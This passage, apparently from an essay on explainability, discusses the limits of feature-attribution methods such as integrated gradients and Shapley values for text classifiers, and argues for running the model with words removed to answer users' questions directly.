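*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues for a different limit, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rely on different features. If one classifier uses "superb" and an equally accurate one uses "wonderful", a single ranking can't be right for both. This is a problem for claims about a task or a training method, but less so for an auditor explaining a single deployed model.

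The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers integrated gradients on text embeddings, because embeddings can vary continuously. But it then concerns small changes in an embedding, whereas users are more likely to ask what happens if a word is missing. Bilodeau and colleagues say their results could extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either kept or removed has only two. If a text has only one removable word, a complete score equals the effect of removing it, which is what the user wants to know.

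A similar problem arises when words interact. The invented scores for "never fails" give the same Shapley values as a model in which "never" adds 1 and "fails" does nothing. Removing "fails" from the full sentence lowers the invented score by 3 but leaves the other model's score unchanged. A user can't tell from the Shapley values which will happen, but can find out by running the model once without "fails". Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly to answer it.
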